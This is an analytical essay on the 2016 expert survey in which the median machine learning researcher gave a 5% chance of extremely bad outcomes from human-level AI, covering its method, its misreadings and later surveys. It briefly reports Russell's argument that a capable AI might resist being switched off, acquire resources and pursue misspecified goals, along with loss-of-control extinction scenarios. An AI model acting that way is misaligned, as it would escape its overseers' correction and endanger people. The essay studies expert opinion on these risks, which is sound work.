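# The 2016 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes from human-level AI

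## The 2016 survey: who was asked, what was asked and what they answered

In 2016 a research team asked machine learning researchers how good or bad it would be for humanity, in the long run, if machines outperformed people at every task. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The median answer was 5%, meaning that half of the researchers gave 5% or less and half gave 5% or more. People have since cited the figure as proof that concern about AI is mainstream, and critics have disputed what it means. Much of that dispute stems from details of the survey.

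Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the survey with the political scientists Allan Dafoe and Baobao Zhang and the Oxford researcher Owain Evans. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gave its name to a series, the ESPAI, which Grace has led since. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) wrote in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that they wanted forecasts policymakers could use. Grace (2017) gave another reason in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*. Quotations from famous people worried about AI showed that the worry was no longer a fringe view, but they could not show how opinion was distributed among everybody else.

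### Earlier polls

In the early 1970s, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of machines ultimately taking over human affairs thought it negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe that poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and report their own from 2012 and 2013, which became the model for the 2016 survey.

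Müller and Bostrom got answers from 170 of 549 people (31%), whom they asked to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact. The average share for "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" was 18%. It was 24% among attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence, 18% among attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 8% among respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, and 6% among members of the Greek AI association. The conference attendees, who gave 115 of the 170 answers, had attended events that Müller and Bostrom organized. The 18% is also hard to compare with a median of 5% because it is a mean, which a few very high answers can raise a lot.

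The 2016 team changed the survey population to people who had clearly not gathered to discuss the risks of AI, and tightened the definition of the machines in question.

### Whom the survey reached

The survey targeted everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The team contacted 1,634 authors and, according to Grace and colleagues, received 352 responses between May 3 and June 28, 2016, a response rate of 21%.

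The invitation was deliberately vague. Grace recalled telling people that the survey was about "progress in the field" and offering them money. Those who clicked through saw a consent page with an estimated median completion time of 12 minutes and a request for best guesses. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* ends with a notice that every tenth participant would receive $250, an average of $25 per participant. The same closing page, which respondents saw after finishing the survey, listed Grace and Salvatier under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization known for its concern about advanced AI.

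Each participant received a random subset of the questions. Participants were asked on the first page when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, or when machines could take over particular occupations, and on the second how fast technology would advance afterwards. The question that produced the 5% figure was the only one on the third of seven pages. The printout contains alternative blocks for several other pages but only one for this page, so probably everyone who got that far saw it. A summary of an argument for why advanced AI might be dangerous came three pages later, too late to influence answers to this question.

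The 5% median is based on answers from about 355 people, a little over a fifth of those contacted. Grace gives the figure of 355, while the journal paper reports 352 "responses". Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed a similar population in 2019 and pooled the answers with those from 2016. Of the 727 pooled answers, 373 date from 2019, which leaves 354 from 2016. They also list 472 people who completed some part of the 2016 survey. This fits Grace's remark that three quarters of those who agreed to take part got as far as the outcome question, since 355 is 75% of 472. Nobody has explained the small differences between the counts, but they are too small to matter.

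### What the question assumed

The outcome question depends on the meaning of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). The survey defined HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them.

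Müller and Bostrom had asked about a less capable HLMI, one that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". AI Impacts changed the definition partly because it feared that earlier respondents had pictured something rather modest. The change matters for the outcome question as well as for forecasts of dates, because the 2016 respondents were judging the consequences of a far more powerful machine, one that beats every worker at every task for less money.

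The survey showed respondents the definition of HLMI and told them to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist". It then asked how positive or negative they expected its "overall impact" on humanity to be "in the long run". Respondents answered by dividing 100% among five options, from extremely good to extremely bad. This wording limits what the 5% can mean in several ways.

The answer is conditional. A respondent who thought HLMI would probably never come still had to imagine that it had, and the 5% is a chance within that imagined world. To get an unconditional probability, one has to multiply by the chance that HLMI ever exists. For someone who puts that chance at 80%:

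P(HLMI exists and its impact is extremely bad) = 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04, or 4%.

The team did not ask for the chance that HLMI would ever exist, so anyone who wants the unconditional figure must estimate that chance themselves. Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll gives some idea of how much doubt there was, even about a weaker kind of machine. When asked for the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never", so they put the chance of its ever arriving below 90%. Only seven ticked "never" for 50%. The correction is therefore probably small for most people and large for a minority.

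The 5% estimate also has no time limit, so an extremely bad outcome in 2400 would count just as much as one in 2040. In Grace and colleagues' combined forecast, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years of the survey. If we accept that forecast and assume that the timing doesn't affect the outcome, the chance that HLMI arrives within 45 years and eventually turns out extremely badly is 0.50 × 0.05, or 2.5%. That is not the chance of a disaster within 45 years, because the harm could come long after HLMI arrives.

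The question was about "overall impact", so respondents had to make a net judgment. Someone who foresaw both mass unemployment and cures for most diseases would have had to weigh one against the other, and might well have answered in the middle of the scale. The question also covered only the impact of HLMI, not harm done by weaker AI systems before HLMI exists.

The survey gave extinction only as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. The "e.g." left room for others, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship, and each respondent had to decide where "on balance bad" stopped and "extremely bad" began. Müller and Bostrom's label had "existential catastrophe" in brackets with no "e.g.", which reads more like a definition. The 5% is therefore an upper limit on the probability the median respondent could have assigned to extinction caused by HLMI, not a direct estimate of it, and the 2016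 answers don't show how close to 5% that probability was. AI Impacts asked separate questions about extinction only in later surveys.

### Five medians that add up to 80%

Grace and colleagues report median answers of 20% for extremely good, 25% for on balance good, 20% for more or less neutral, 10% for on balance bad and 5% for extremely bad. These medians add up to 80%, although each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%.

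There is no mistake here. Each median comes from a separate ranking of the answers to one option, and the person in the middle of one ranking need not be in the middle of the next. Three invented respondents are enough to reproduce the published figures exactly:

| Kind of impact | Respondent A | Respondent B | Respondent C | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 70% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 30% |
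| On balance good | 25% | 45% | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 5% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| On balance bad | 0% | 10% | 15% | 10% | 8.3% |
| Extremely bad | 0% | 5% | 60% | 5% | 21.7% |
| Sum | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

A is an optimist, C expects disaster and B is somewhere between them. The medians leave out A's 70% and C's 60%, which make up most of the strong opinion in the table, so they add up to less than 100%. Means always add up to 100% when each person's answers do.

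The table also shows that a median can hide how much people disagree. C could have put 6% or 95% on an extremely bad outcome and the median in that row would still be 5%, while the mean would range from about 4% to 33%. A median of 5% could come from a field in which nearly everyone thinks the risk is about one in twenty, or from a field split between people who see no risk and people who think the risk is very high, as long as the middle answer is 5%.

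Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, reports that 3% of the 2016 respondents gave the worst option a probability of at least 50%, which would be about 11 people. She also warns that "median 5%" is often misread to mean that 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome.

Grace and colleagues did not publish a mean for the worst option. It was probably higher than the median of 5%, because the mean was well above the median in later surveys. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the mean was 7% and the median 2%. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the mean was 14% and the median 5%. Zhang and colleagues also calculated a different average for the 2016 survey. They scored the five options from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad and weighted each score by the probability the respondent had given it. The result was 0.52, about halfway between "more or less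 neutral" and "on balance good".

### Who did not answer

Nearly four fifths of the researchers contacted never answered, so the results may suffer from non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not. In the preprint, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) described their sample as larger and more representative than that of any earlier study of AI experts. In the journal version a year later, they dropped the comparison and called the sample large and representative.

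To check for non-response bias, the survey team drew a random sample of 399 authors who had not responded, looked up public information about them, and compared them with the respondents. The team concluded that the differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin were small, and that it could rule out a large bias due to these characteristics, but not one due to characteristics it had not measured.

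"Small" understates the differences. Respondents had an average of 2,740 citations, about 40% fewer than the non-respondents' 4,528. They had also spent less time in the field, 8.6 years since starting their PhDs compared with 11.1. Both differences are statistically significant (p = 0.011 and p = 0.00006), meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large. A few very highly cited non-respondents don't explain the citation gap, since it is about as large when the citation counts are compared on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of extreme values. Women made up 5% of respondents and 10% of non-respondents. Only the regions where people had taken their first degrees showed no significant difference.

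This comparison covers 406 respondents, but the same paper reports 352 responses, and Grace and colleagues don't explain the difference. Since 472 people completed some part of the survey, the 406 may include some who stopped early. If so, the comparison describes a somewhat different group from the one that produced the 5%.

Grace and colleagues found that neither citations nor seniority predicted researchers' forecasts of when HLMI would arrive. They published no such check for the outcome question, so their published results don't show whether younger and less cited researchers answered it differently. Fame probably doesn't explain the low figure from the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll, because the ordinary members of the Greek association gave an even lower one.

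The survey also sampled only researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, and the team acknowledged that they represent machine learning, not the whole of AI. The team pointed to a 2017 survey in which the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked AI and robotics experts a nearly identical question about HLMI. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI experts and 2065 among the roboticists, close to the machine learning researchers' 2057. This similarity is reassuring about dates but is not evidence that the groups would agree about good and bad outcomes, and Grace and colleagues allowed that they might differ on other topics. Although the respondents all published in machine learning, a third said that they had given little or very little thought to when HLMI would be developed.

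The 5% median could be far from the median for all 1,634 authors, because 1,282 of them (78%) did not respond. If every nonrespondent would have answered 0%, the median for the whole group would be 0%, and if every one would have answered 100%, it would be 100%. When fewer than half of a group respond, the responses alone cannot rule out any median for the whole group.

For the median of the whole population to be 5% or higher, at least 818 of the 1,634 authors must put the chance at 5% or higher. At least 176 of the 352 respondents did, which leaves up to 642 to come from the 1,282 who did not respond, or about half of that group. The published median therefore holds for the whole population if nonrespondents were about as likely as respondents to put the chance at 5% or higher. If only 40% of nonrespondents would have done so, the true median would probably be lower, though how much lower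 depends on how many respondents answered exactly 5%.

The vague invitation is the best reason to think that the two groups were alike in this respect. People who ignored an email about progress in the field could not have been reacting to a question about extinction that they had never seen. They may still have differed in how much they cared about the future of AI, whether out of hope or fear. About 117 more people opened the survey but left without answering the outcome question. Most of them are very unlikely to have left because of the word "extinction", since the earlier questions covered only dates and the pace of progress, but a few may have read it and closed the page.

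## How the 5% figure became evidence of mainstream concern, 2017 to 2022

Grace and colleagues gave the 5% median one sentence in the main text of their 2017 preprint. That sentence follows the medians for good outcomes, under the finding that researchers thought high-level machine intelligence would probably turn out well but could be catastrophic.

In *Some survey results!*, a blog post from June 8, 2017, Grace reported "broad support among ML researchers" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments, and she counted the 5% figure as part of the evidence. She also thought the survey had confirmed a recent perception that AI risk had become a mainstream concern in the field.

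She wrote that the median researcher saw "a one in twenty chance" that AI would turn out extremely bad overall. This keeps the median but drops the condition that respondents had to assume HLMI would exist, and refers only to "AI". She was also less sure of this number than of the broad support. She wrote that it was especially notable for a group of scientists to give their own project a 5% chance of something near human extinction, but that it "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities or something". Critics later emphasized that possibility.

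There was already a public dispute about whether experts were worried. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni had argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He cited a survey that asked only when superintelligence would arrive, in which 67.5% of respondents answered that it was more than 25 years away. Allan Dafoe, a co-author of the 2016 survey, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. Etzioni responded that scientists should assess statements about the risk with data. The 2016 survey provided such data, because it asked about dates and outcomes separately.

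### Press coverage in 2017

Most journalists who reported the 5% figure found it comforting. AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* lists 23 outlets and blogs that covered the survey and notes that they usually described the chance of catastrophe as low. The *Daily Mail* and the Finnish magazine *Tekniikan Maailma* treated it as good news. *New Scientist* considered it less alarming than the high chance of major social change.

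The online magazine *Inverse* ran Lubin's article under an alarming headline, *There's a 5% Chance A.I. Leads to Extinction-Level Disaster*, which presents the figure as a fact about the world. The headline leaves out the researchers, the condition that HLMI exists, and the "e.g." before extinction. The article itself restores the "e.g." and calls the experts generally optimistic, but it gives the five medians as what researchers said "on average". The mean for the worst option was probably above 5%, so this error made the researchers look less worried than they were.

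### Ord's argument and a later retelling

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made the most careful use of the figure as evidence of mainstream concern in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, which are threats to humanity's whole long-term future. The online post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces the relevant pages. Ord was answering Etzioni, whom he quotes as calling the case for existential risk from AI "very much a fringe argument". Ord concedes that if the people working in AI really were unconcerned, that would be a good reason for skepticism.

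He then cites three results from the survey: 70% of the researchers agreed with Russell's broad argument for AI risk, 48% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and half put the chance of an extremely bad long-term impact at 5% or more. He asks in how many other fields the typical leading researcher would see a one in twenty chance that the field's ultimate goal would be extremely bad for humanity.

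Ord reports the median correctly, keeps the "e.g.", and implies the condition by writing of the impact "of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). His description of the respondents as "leading" researchers is generous, because they were drawn from everyone who had published at either of two conferences in one year. Many were highly cited, but Grace and colleagues put the respondents' median career length at six years. Ord also moves from "extremely bad" to "existential catastrophe", a narrower category than the one respondents saw.

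The book adds a caveat: "Of course this doesn't prove that the risks are real." An authorized excerpt, Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), is slightly more confident. It omits that sentence and calls the survey "the best window" into what AI researchers believe, where the book has "perhaps the best window".

In 2021, *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, misreported the median as a share of researchers. It describes a survey of 1,634 experts, "5% of whom predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome". The post cites the survey only as a baseline for a newer one of people who work on AI safety and governance, whose median estimate of catastrophe was about 10%. But 1,634 is the number of people the team contacted, not the number who answered, and a median of 5% doesn't mean that 5% of researchers predicted catastrophe. The error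 makes concern look like the view of a small minority, which is the opposite of what Ord used the figure to show.

The better-known claim that half of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance comes from the 2022 survey, though it has the same form as Ord's sentence.

### What the argument needs

Grace and Ord rely on much the same reasoning. Machine learning researchers know the technology, and people who have built careers on it can be expected to think well of it. If the typical researcher still gives a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, nobody can dismiss the worry as one that only outsiders hold.

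The survey is good evidence for the modest conclusion that people inside the field share the concern, even if the 5% is inaccurate and the sample isn't very representative. If every researcher who ignored the invitation would have answered 0%, the 176 or more respondents who answered 5% or higher would still make up about 11% of the 1,634 researchers invited, which is too many to be a fringe. The main objection is that people who write "5%" don't mean much by it.

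The survey also included a question about AI risk that didn't involve probabilities. Respondents read a passage by Russell and were asked whether it pointed to an important problem. Russell argues that a machine that is very good at making decisions may pursue an objective that doesn't fully match human values, and may push whatever the objective leaves out to undesirable extremes. He adds that such a machine will tend to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. Seventy percent of respondents thought this was at least a moderately important problem.

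Even if the 5% figure shows that concern about extremely bad outcomes is mainstream, it doesn't follow that the field expects serious danger or that the risk really is about 5%.

### Does the field expect serious danger?

Three questions from the survey bear on this directly. The table gives the answers in order, from least to most concerned.

| Does Russell's argument point at an important problem? | How valuable is work on it today, compared with other AI problems? | How much should society prioritize AI safety research? |
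|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem: 11% | Much less valuable: 22% | Much less than now: 5% |
| Not an important problem: 19% | Less valuable: 41% | Less: 6% |
| Moderately important: 31% | As valuable: 28% | About the same: 41% |
| Very important: 34% | More valuable: 7% | More: 35% |
| Among the most important in the field: 5% | Much more valuable: 1.4% | Much more: 12% |

In the first two columns, which are about the same problem, 70% accepted that the problem was at least moderately important, but 63% thought that working on it in 2016 was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. Only about 8% thought it more valuable. Grace's blog post describes the same answers by saying that a third of researchers considered the work at least as valuable as other work. That is accurate, but it is hard to call this broad support for the conclusions of AI safety arguments, which had much less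 support than the premises.

The two views are compatible, since a researcher might believe that the problem will matter a great deal once machines are far more capable, but that little useful work is possible until then. Respondents don't seem to have ranked the work low because they expected the problem to be easy, since 33% thought it harder than other problems in AI and 26% thought it easier, with the rest in between.

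Ord writes that the real disagreement among researchers is over whether a potential threat that looks decades away "should be of concern to us now". The survey question closest to that disagreement was about the value of working on Russell's problem today, and 63% took the less urgent side. Ord cites the 70% who agreed with Russell but leaves out the 63%. His conclusion that concern is not fringe still holds, but the omission would lead a reader to think that researchers felt more urgency than they reported.

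The answers about society's priorities are more favorable to safety research. Grace and colleagues report that 48%, just short of a majority, wanted it prioritized more and 12% wanted it prioritized less, though the rounded figures in their table add up to 47% and 11%. "About the same" was the most popular single answer, yet they summarize the finding as "Society should prioritize research aimed at minimizing the potential risks of AI". *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a later survey of AI and machine learning researchers, found more support, with 68% saying that AI safety, broadly defined, should be a higher priority.

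The 2016 survey also defined safety research broadly. According to AI Impacts, respondents read that it meant any AI research aimed mainly at minimizing risks rather than improving capabilities. The examples included research on long-term existential risks, but also making algorithms easier for people to interpret, formally verifying AI systems, and studying policies to spread the benefits of AI. Someone who had never considered extinction could easily have asked for more of this research. Conversely, as Grace pointed out, someone who thinks disaster very likely may see no use in safety research because they think the situation is hopeless.

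Respondents were even more skeptical of a scenario that often accompanies arguments for AI risk, in which machines take over research and each improvement speeds up the next. Half of them gave this "intelligence explosion" argument a 40% chance or less of being broadly correct. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 50% chance within thirty years, so many of them had more doubt about how quickly this would happen than about whether it would.

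### What researchers thought the public had wrong

The team also asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Grace (2017) reports in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?* that most of the 118 people who answered thought misunderstandings played a large part. Seventy-four of them described the misunderstandings they had in mind, and some named more than one.

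The most common complaint was that the public thinks AI is further along than it is. Thirteen respondents said that people underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress, ten that they overestimate what existing systems can do, and nine that they underestimate how far those systems are from handling open-ended tasks. Eleven objected to the idea that AI will control people or come into conflict with them. Smaller groups blamed fiction, poor reporting, or the belief that AI will be humanlike. Very few thought the public was too relaxed. Two said that people underestimate systemic social risks, and two that they overestimate how far away strong AI is.

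The question lumped together very different worries, so even if researchers mostly put public worry down to error, they may have shared some of it. Grace observed that "people's concerns" covered both Russell's argument about badly specified objectives and press stories about killer robots, and that respondents may have been correcting the second. She also suspected that they misread the first. In her experience, AI researchers often assume that nobody should worry about a danger decades in advance, so they infer that anyone who is worried expects dangerous AI soon. A respondent who complained about exaggerated timelines could therefore still have given 5% to an extremely bad outcome, and many probably did.

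### Is the risk really 5%?

Treating the researchers' 5% as the actual risk assumes that they are good at this kind of forecast. Grace and colleagues raise this doubt, citing a long-term study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They give two reasons for more optimism about AI forecasts. Progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular over long periods, and combining many people's forecasts usually improves on a random individual's. These are reasons to trust forecasts of technical progress, but they give much less support to forecasts of whether the result will be good for humanity, because there is no series of past cases to extrapolate from.

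The respondents contradicted one another even on dates when the question changed. In the combined forecasts, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, but full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, had a 50% chance only within 122 years. Machines that can do every task can do every job, so full automation can't come later than HLMI. The respondents' forecasts about their own technology were inconsistent by 77 years, so it would be rash to treat their answer about extremely bad outcomes as a measurement.

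Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, noticed this. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, cites the survey's forecasts of dates but advises against giving the specific numbers much weight. He also arrives at a risk of about 5%, which might look like independent confirmation of the survey. It is a different quantity. Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power over people would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and he got there by multiplying his own probabilities for six steps:

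0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

The first number is his probability that sufficiently capable systems will be possible and affordable to build by 2070. Survey respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist, so a fairer comparison leaves that step out, which raises Carlsmith's figure to about 8%. He wrote that his estimate moved between roughly 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations on his mind. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

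## What repeat surveys found, 2019 to 2026

Researchers repeated the outcome question in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The median answer for an extremely bad outcome was 2% in 2019 and 5% in both 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts does not appear to have published the 2024 results.

| Survey | Authors from | Contacted | Responses | Answers to the outcome question | Median for "extremely bad" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
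| 2016 ESPAI | NIPS, ICML | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | – | 5% | 9% |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | NeurIPS, ICML | 2,652 | 524 (20%) | 373 | 2% | 7% |
| 2022 ESPAI | NeurIPS, ICML | about 4,271 | 738 (17%) | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 ESPAI | six venues | about 20,000 | 2,778 (15%) | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The 2016 mean of 9% comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which lists the 2016 averages beside the 2022 ones.

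### 2019: a lower median and a weaker machine

Zhang and colleagues contacted everyone who had published at ICML or NeurIPS in 2018. They ran the survey in September and October 2019, and sent a corrected version in March 2020 because a technical error had left some questions out of some people's surveys. Their paper describes a sample of 296 researchers, which counts only those who gave usable forecasts of dates. The outcome question received 373 answers, including some from 2016 respondents whom the team had contacted again.

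The wording of the outcome question hardly changed, but the definition of the AI it asked about did. In 2016, machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2019, most respondents instead read a definition of "human-level machine intelligence" that required machines to collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. Machines could meet this definition even if they failed at nearly a tenth of the tasks and cost more than the people they outperformed.

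A weaker machine might well look less dangerous, and AI Impacts warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own because of changes like this one. But the definition may not have mattered much. The people contacted again from 2016 got the old definition, and their overall scores for the outcome, on a scale from +2 to −2, did not differ significantly from everybody else's. However, only 84 people from 2016 responded, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect, and it covered only the overall scores, not the answers about the worst option.

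It is also unclear whether the field had become more optimistic. The overall score rose from 0.52 to 0.59, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in twelve (p = 0.08), and the mean for the worst option fell only from 9% to 7%. The median fell further, from 5% to 2%, because people tend to answer in round numbers, which makes the median jump between a few values. The share of respondents giving 5% or more went from at least half to less than half, which could be a change of only a few percentage points.

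### 2022: the same median, a gloomier field

For the 2022 ESPAI, AI Impacts returned to the 2016 definition of HLMI. The team randomly divided people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 between this survey and one run by others, and contacted about 4,271. Of these, 738 responded between June 12 and August 3, and 559 (about 13% of those contacted) answered the outcome question.

The median for the worst outcome was 5% again, but the other answers had moved. The mean for the worst outcome had risen from 9% to 14%, and the median for "extremely good" had halved, from 20% to 10%. Scoring the 2022 means in the way that Zhang and colleagues scored the earlier surveys gives:

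(2 × 0.24) + 0.26 − 0.17 − (2 × 0.14) = 0.29

That is a little over half the 2016 score of 0.52. Anyone who followed only the 5% would have missed this.

The respondents also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave the worst outcome no chance, and 48% gave it at least 10%. If about a dozen more of the 559 had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have been 10%, and AI Impacts would have reported that researchers' estimate of the risk had doubled since 2016.

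### 2023: six venues and a lower mean

AI Impacts ran the survey again in October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, this time also inviting authors from the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports both this survey and the previous one. It appeared in a journal in October 2025.

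The median was 5% for the third time in the series. The mean fell back to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. With samples of this size, a ten-point drop is too large to be due to chance. The new venues don't seem to explain it either, since the respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total, held very similar opinions to the full sample. Respondents did not become more pessimistic, which is slightly odd because they now expected HLMI much sooner. The combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 in a little over a year.

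The 2023 median depended less on a few respondents' answers than the previous one did. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and about a fifth of all respondents gave it at least 5% but less than 10%. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Seniority had little effect on the answers.

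The mean probability given to the worst outcome has returned to its 2016 level, but the median for "extremely good" was still 10% in 2023, below its 2016 level.

Concern rose more clearly on the questions that didn't involve probabilities. In 2016, 70% of respondents thought Russell's argument about badly specified objectives pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and in 2022, 82% did. The share who considered work on that problem less valuable than other work in AI fell from 63% to 40%. In 2016, just under half wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, compared with 70% in 2023. Even so, 55% of those asked in 2023 thought people's concerns about future risks from AI were "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" due to misunderstandings of AI research.

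### The questions about extinction

The outcome question mentions extinction only as an example, so AI Impacts added two questions about extinction in 2022 and gave each to a random subset of respondents. The general one asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The narrower one asked how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same result. In 2023 AI Impacts added a version of the general question with a 100-year limit.

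| What AI would have to do | Median in 2022 (answers) | Median in 2023 (answers) | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% (149) | 5% (1,321) | 47% |
| Cause it through loss of human control | 10% (162) | 10% (661) | 51% |
| Cause it within 100 years | – | 5% (655) | 41% |

The first two medians, 5% for human extinction caused by AI advances and 10% for extinction caused by losing control of AI systems, would contradict each other if one person gave both. Extinction from loss of control is one form of extinction caused by AI advances, so the general event must be at least as likely. It also includes other routes to extinction, such as a government deliberately using an AI system that it fully controls.

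The 2022 medians of 5% and 10% came from two separate groups, one of 149 people and one of 162, and nobody got both questions. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests that this alone might explain the difference, since the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. For example, if 49% of one group and 51% of the other answered at least 10%, and the next answer down was 5% in both groups, the medians would be 5% and 10% even though the groups hardly differed.

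Random assignment doesn't fully excuse the gap, however, because two random groups should resemble each other. If the gap is real, some researchers would contradict themselves when asked both questions. The same two medians recurred in 2023, with several times as many answers, but the shares behind them were only four points apart. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. AI Impacts also mentions the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to find a specific story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. Chance and this heuristic both remain possible explanations.

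Grace and colleagues note that the extinction questions got answers similar to those for the original question. They take this as a sign that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents had imagined involved extinction or permanent disempowerment. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't separate extinction from disempowerment. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defense of the survey's methods, Grace concedes that the share for literal extinction is unclear and may be low, because some respondents wrote in other kinds of catastrophe.

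A question about extinction alone got a somewhat lower answer in a 2022 forecasting study that Grace and colleagues cite. Karger and colleagues asked how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100, and the median AI expert answered 3%. The group was small and the 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.5% to 10%, so this is weak evidence that the word "disempowerment" raises the figure.

### "Half of AI researchers"

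AI Impacts lists ten press pieces that cited the 2022 survey, five of them in *The New York Times*. The most widely repeated version of its findings was that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. In May 2023, Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* called this claim untrue and blamed the physicist Max Tegmark, the technology critic Tristan Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, among others, for repeating it.

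The claim could rest on the median answer of 10% to the question about losing control, or on the 48% of respondents who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance on the original question. The general extinction question matches the claim best, and its median answer was 5%.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also checked the claim in 2023, in a post whose title begins "Do half of AI researchers believe". She objected that few people had answered the question behind it, which was about losing control. That question had 162 answers, from 22% of the respondents and under 4% of the researchers AI Impacts had contacted, so "half of AI researchers" could mean as few as 81 people.

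Grace responds to this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* by saying that the missing people were never shown the question. To ask more questions without making the survey longer, the team showed most questions to only 5% to 50% of respondents. Because these subsets were random, their answers give an unbiased estimate of how all the respondents would have answered. In 2023, 97% of respondents answered the outcome question and 95% answered one of the three extinction questions.

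Grace is right that a small random subset isn't a biased one. With 162 answers, the share of people giving at least 10% is accurate to within about eight points either way, as an estimate for all respondents. That margin is wide for a claim about "half" of them, especially when a few answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. Grace's reply also fits the 2023 survey better than the 2022 one, in which the two extinction questions together had 311 answers, from 42% of respondents. Randomly dividing respondents also can't correct for any bias caused by researchers not responding.

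In the larger 2023 survey, 47% of the 1,321 people who answered the general extinction question gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI. That is close to the popular claim, though the claim leaves out disempowerment and refers to researchers in general rather than those who responded. Sundin's flat "no" is therefore too strong.

The 2023 figures do not establish a consensus, though a 2025 proposal for a treaty on superintelligence cited them as a sign of one. On the outcome question, 42% of respondents gave the worst outcome a chance of less than 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. Respondents came closest to agreeing that the outcome was uncertain, with 64% giving some chance to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome.

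### After the 2023 survey

AI Impacts ran the ESPAI for a fourth time in 2024. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked on an online forum for newer surveys with a result like the 5% (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025). Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon", and in October described them as "coming soon". They do not seem to have appeared by December 2026, so the latest published answers to the outcome question are three years old.

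In a different survey, reported on November 7, 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). There is no evidence that this survey belongs to the ESPAI series.

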